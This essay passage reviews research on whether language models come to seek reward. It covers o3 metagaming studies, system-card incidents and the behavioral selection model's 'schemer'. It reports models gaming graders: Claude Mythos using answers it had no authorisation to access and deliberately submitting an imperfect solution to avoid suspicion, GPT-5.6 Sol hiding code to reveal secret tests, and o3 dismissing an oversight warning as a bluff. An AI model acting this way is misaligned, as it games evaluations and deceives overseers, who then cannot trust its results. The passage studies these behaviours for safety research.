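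The safety training that followed had mixed effects. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In a test that gives the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop in the first test means the model had better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasons down.

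Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in production training. According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers didn't intend can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the late o3 checkpoint some of the same tests and found no such misbehaviour. The two results are compatible, because this checkpoint had rarely succeeded at reward hacking. Together they suggest that a model can become more attentive to its grader without becoming broadly malicious.

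### Evidence from system cards

Højmark and colleagues draw on three of Anthropic's *system cards* from 2026, which are reports that developers publish on the testing and safety of a new model. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted their answers. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Researchers who read only a model's written reasoning would miss these cases.

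In another case, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Using the answers was reward hacking, but the deliberate imperfection suggests that the model was also responding to what it expected a reviewer to notice. This single incident doesn't show what it would have done if it had believed that nobody would check.

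The evidence on Claude Fable 5 comes closer to a causal test. The model's internal activity differs between environments that are easier and harder to hack, and this difference became stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward. Part of the loss could instead come from damage to other abilities, because changing a network's activity rarely affects only one thing.

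The independent evaluator METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a task's secret tests. This kind of reward hacking targets the grader directly and requires more understanding of it than an accidental exploit like the one in CoastRunners.

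### Habits and graded episodes

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks such findings give a misleading picture of ordinary use. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 essay, he distinguishes habits instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. A habit persists even when the model learns that the habit no longer has a purpose, whereas flexible pursuit adapts. His example is Claude Fable's writing style. The model can explain accurately why its mannerisms annoy a particular user, but it keeps using them. A model trying to please the user, or a judge of the user's satisfaction, would stop.

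According to nostalgebraist, models pursue reward mainly in situations that look like training tasks, with a clear goal and a way to score the result. He finds it remarkable that models trained so heavily on graded tasks can give good advice on software design, where nothing resembles a grader. Their skills seem to carry over to ordinary work better than their pursuit of reward does.

In the comments, a co-author of the o3 studies objected that nostalgebraist relied too much on his own experience, and that other users regularly see models hack rewards in everyday programming. nostalgebraist accepted this and said he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe their graders want. How often this happens outside tasks that resemble training remains in dispute. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and they tested mostly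 coding. Running the contrastive test on ordinary conversations would help settle the dispute. If nostalgebraist is right, the two copies should behave almost identically there.

### Which motives training selects

If training selects for behaviour that earns reward, it selects for any motive that produces that behaviour. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed this idea in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). In their model, a pattern of thought gains influence over an AI system to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

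To illustrate their argument, suppose again that a fifth of the robot's training rooms have a wire. A robot that only wants tidy rooms earns 0.5 per step on average. A robot that presses whenever there is a wire earns 0.6, and it could do so for at least three reasons. It might want reward for its own sake. It might want something else, such as control of the building next year, and expect that only robots with high rewards will still be in use by then. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a system a *schemer*. Or it might have no general aim, only two habits, one for rooms with a wire and one for rooms without.

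All three robots earn the same reward in training, but they differ afterwards. If a new room has a lever that delivers reward, the reward-seeker pulls the lever and the robot with two habits ignores it. Developers could also run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an *honest test*, in which the developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour, such as tipping trash onto the floor, while planning to retrain any robot that accepts. The reward-seeker takes the offer. The schemer declines because accepting would reveal what it is, and it might then lose its place in the building.

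Reward doesn't favour any of these three motives over the others, so Mallen and Shlegeris turn to implicit priors, their term for everything else that makes a motive more or less likely to form. A general motive may need fewer of the network's parameters than a long list of habits, and it works in new environments where no habit exists. But habits need less reasoning, and a handful may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader. Many possible long-term aims would lead to scheming, which makes it more likely to form. However, a schemer has to work out repeatedly why reward serves its aim, and training might simplify this into wanting reward directly.

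Motives that the developers intended can also survive training, even if they lead to slightly less reward. Training never reaches the best possible policy, and many models finish it without ever trying a reward hack that would have increased their reward. Developers also test models and retrain those that behave badly. This works against open reward-seekers, but it could favour schemers that can pass the tests.

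The contrastive results fit this model and narrow the possible explanations somewhat. A fixed set of coding habits cannot explain why a late o3 checkpoint changes its behaviour after reading about a grader's preferences, but a rule such as "in coding tasks, do what the grader wants" could. The results do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means, because both would do what the grader wants in these tests.

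*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes an even simpler test, which had the same difficulty. The user asks for an even or an odd number, while a hint in the prompt indicates that the opposite answer earns the reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It did so even when it had to decode the hint from Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning if it did, and in some of these cases it dismissed the warning as a bluff.

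Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Turner's comparison. The user's request was the whole task, and the model gave it up for what it took to be a reward. But the model often went back and forth between many interpretations of the prompt, including that the developers wanted it to follow the hint. The prompt also attached a lower reward to the task, so the model never had to choose between the task alone and reward alone.

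A commenter on this experiment argued that only something close to a pure reward-seeker would behave so openly, since a schemer would avoid revealing itself. The reply was that the checkpoint had not yet been through safety training and had little reason to expect a penalty for open misbehaviour. It might also have expected developers to deploy it anyway. An honest test can distinguish reward-seeking from scheming only if the model believes the offer and expects accepting it to have consequences, and this model tended to doubt almost everything about its tests.

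Mallen and Shlegeris list other limitations of their model. If each change to a network depends heavily on earlier ones, the order of events in training could matter more than which motive would earn the most reward. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names reflection as the model's most important omission. A system that thinks about its own motives may change them in ways that cannot be predicted from selection on behaviour.

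### What pretrained models already know

Gwern argues that Turner's thesis concerns the wrong class of systems. A language model learns from a huge amount of text written by people, who plan using a model of the world, so it learns to imitate planners. On Gwern's view, such a model will optimise reward once it is intelligent enough and knows enough about its situation, even if its developers later train it with a model-free policy gradient.

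The contrastive test supports part of this claim. After finetuning on the documents, the copies received no reward for using double quotation marks or keeping promises. They learned a fact about the grader from text and combined it with a disposition they already had. A simple habit of repeating rewarded actions cannot explain this. The behaviour requires something like a model of the grader, as Gwern's argument would lead one to expect.

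Knowing how to get reward doesn't imply wanting it, however. People also plan with models of the world, yet many would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them only pleasant experiences. The early o3 checkpoint had the same pretraining as the late one, but whether it broke promises depended much less on what it believed about the grader. Gwern could reply that the early checkpoint was less capable or knew less about its situation. Højmark and colleagues checked whether the increase arose because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither could explain it. Pretraining probably made reward-seeking possible, and reinforcement learning made it more frequent.

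### What would count against Turner's thesis

These results are consistent with Turner's central point that selection by reward does not by itself make a system aim at reward. Turner allows that training could produce a reward optimiser from a model that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, and a pretrained model that sometimes reasons about its grader may be such a model. This mechanism would produce a rise in metagaming like the one seen during o3's training. The CoinRun results, the invented details in the small models' answers and Claude's persistent mannerisms also fit Turner's account that reward builds habits.

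The evidence does count against Turner's expectation that agents would not come to care much about reward by default. OpenAI trained o3 to be capable and did not set out to make it care about graders, yet its behaviour increasingly came to depend on them. One training run cannot show that this is typical. If the contrastive measure stayed flat in other large runs, especially runs with accurate graders, his expectation would look more plausible for most training, and reward-seeking would look like a result of particular environments. If the measure rose in nearly all of them, his expectation would be wrong for language models trained in this way, although the logical point would still hold.

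A contrastive test could also check directly whether a model meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. One copy of the model would learn that the grader gives full marks for an empty file and none for working code, and the other copy would learn the reverse. A reward optimiser would hand in the empty file in the first case and the code in the second, even if users plainly wanted the code both times. If late checkpoints did this reliably, including on tasks unlike those in training, they would meet the definition. If they followed the grader on quotation marks and promises but still wrote the code, reward would be one of several influences on their behaviour.
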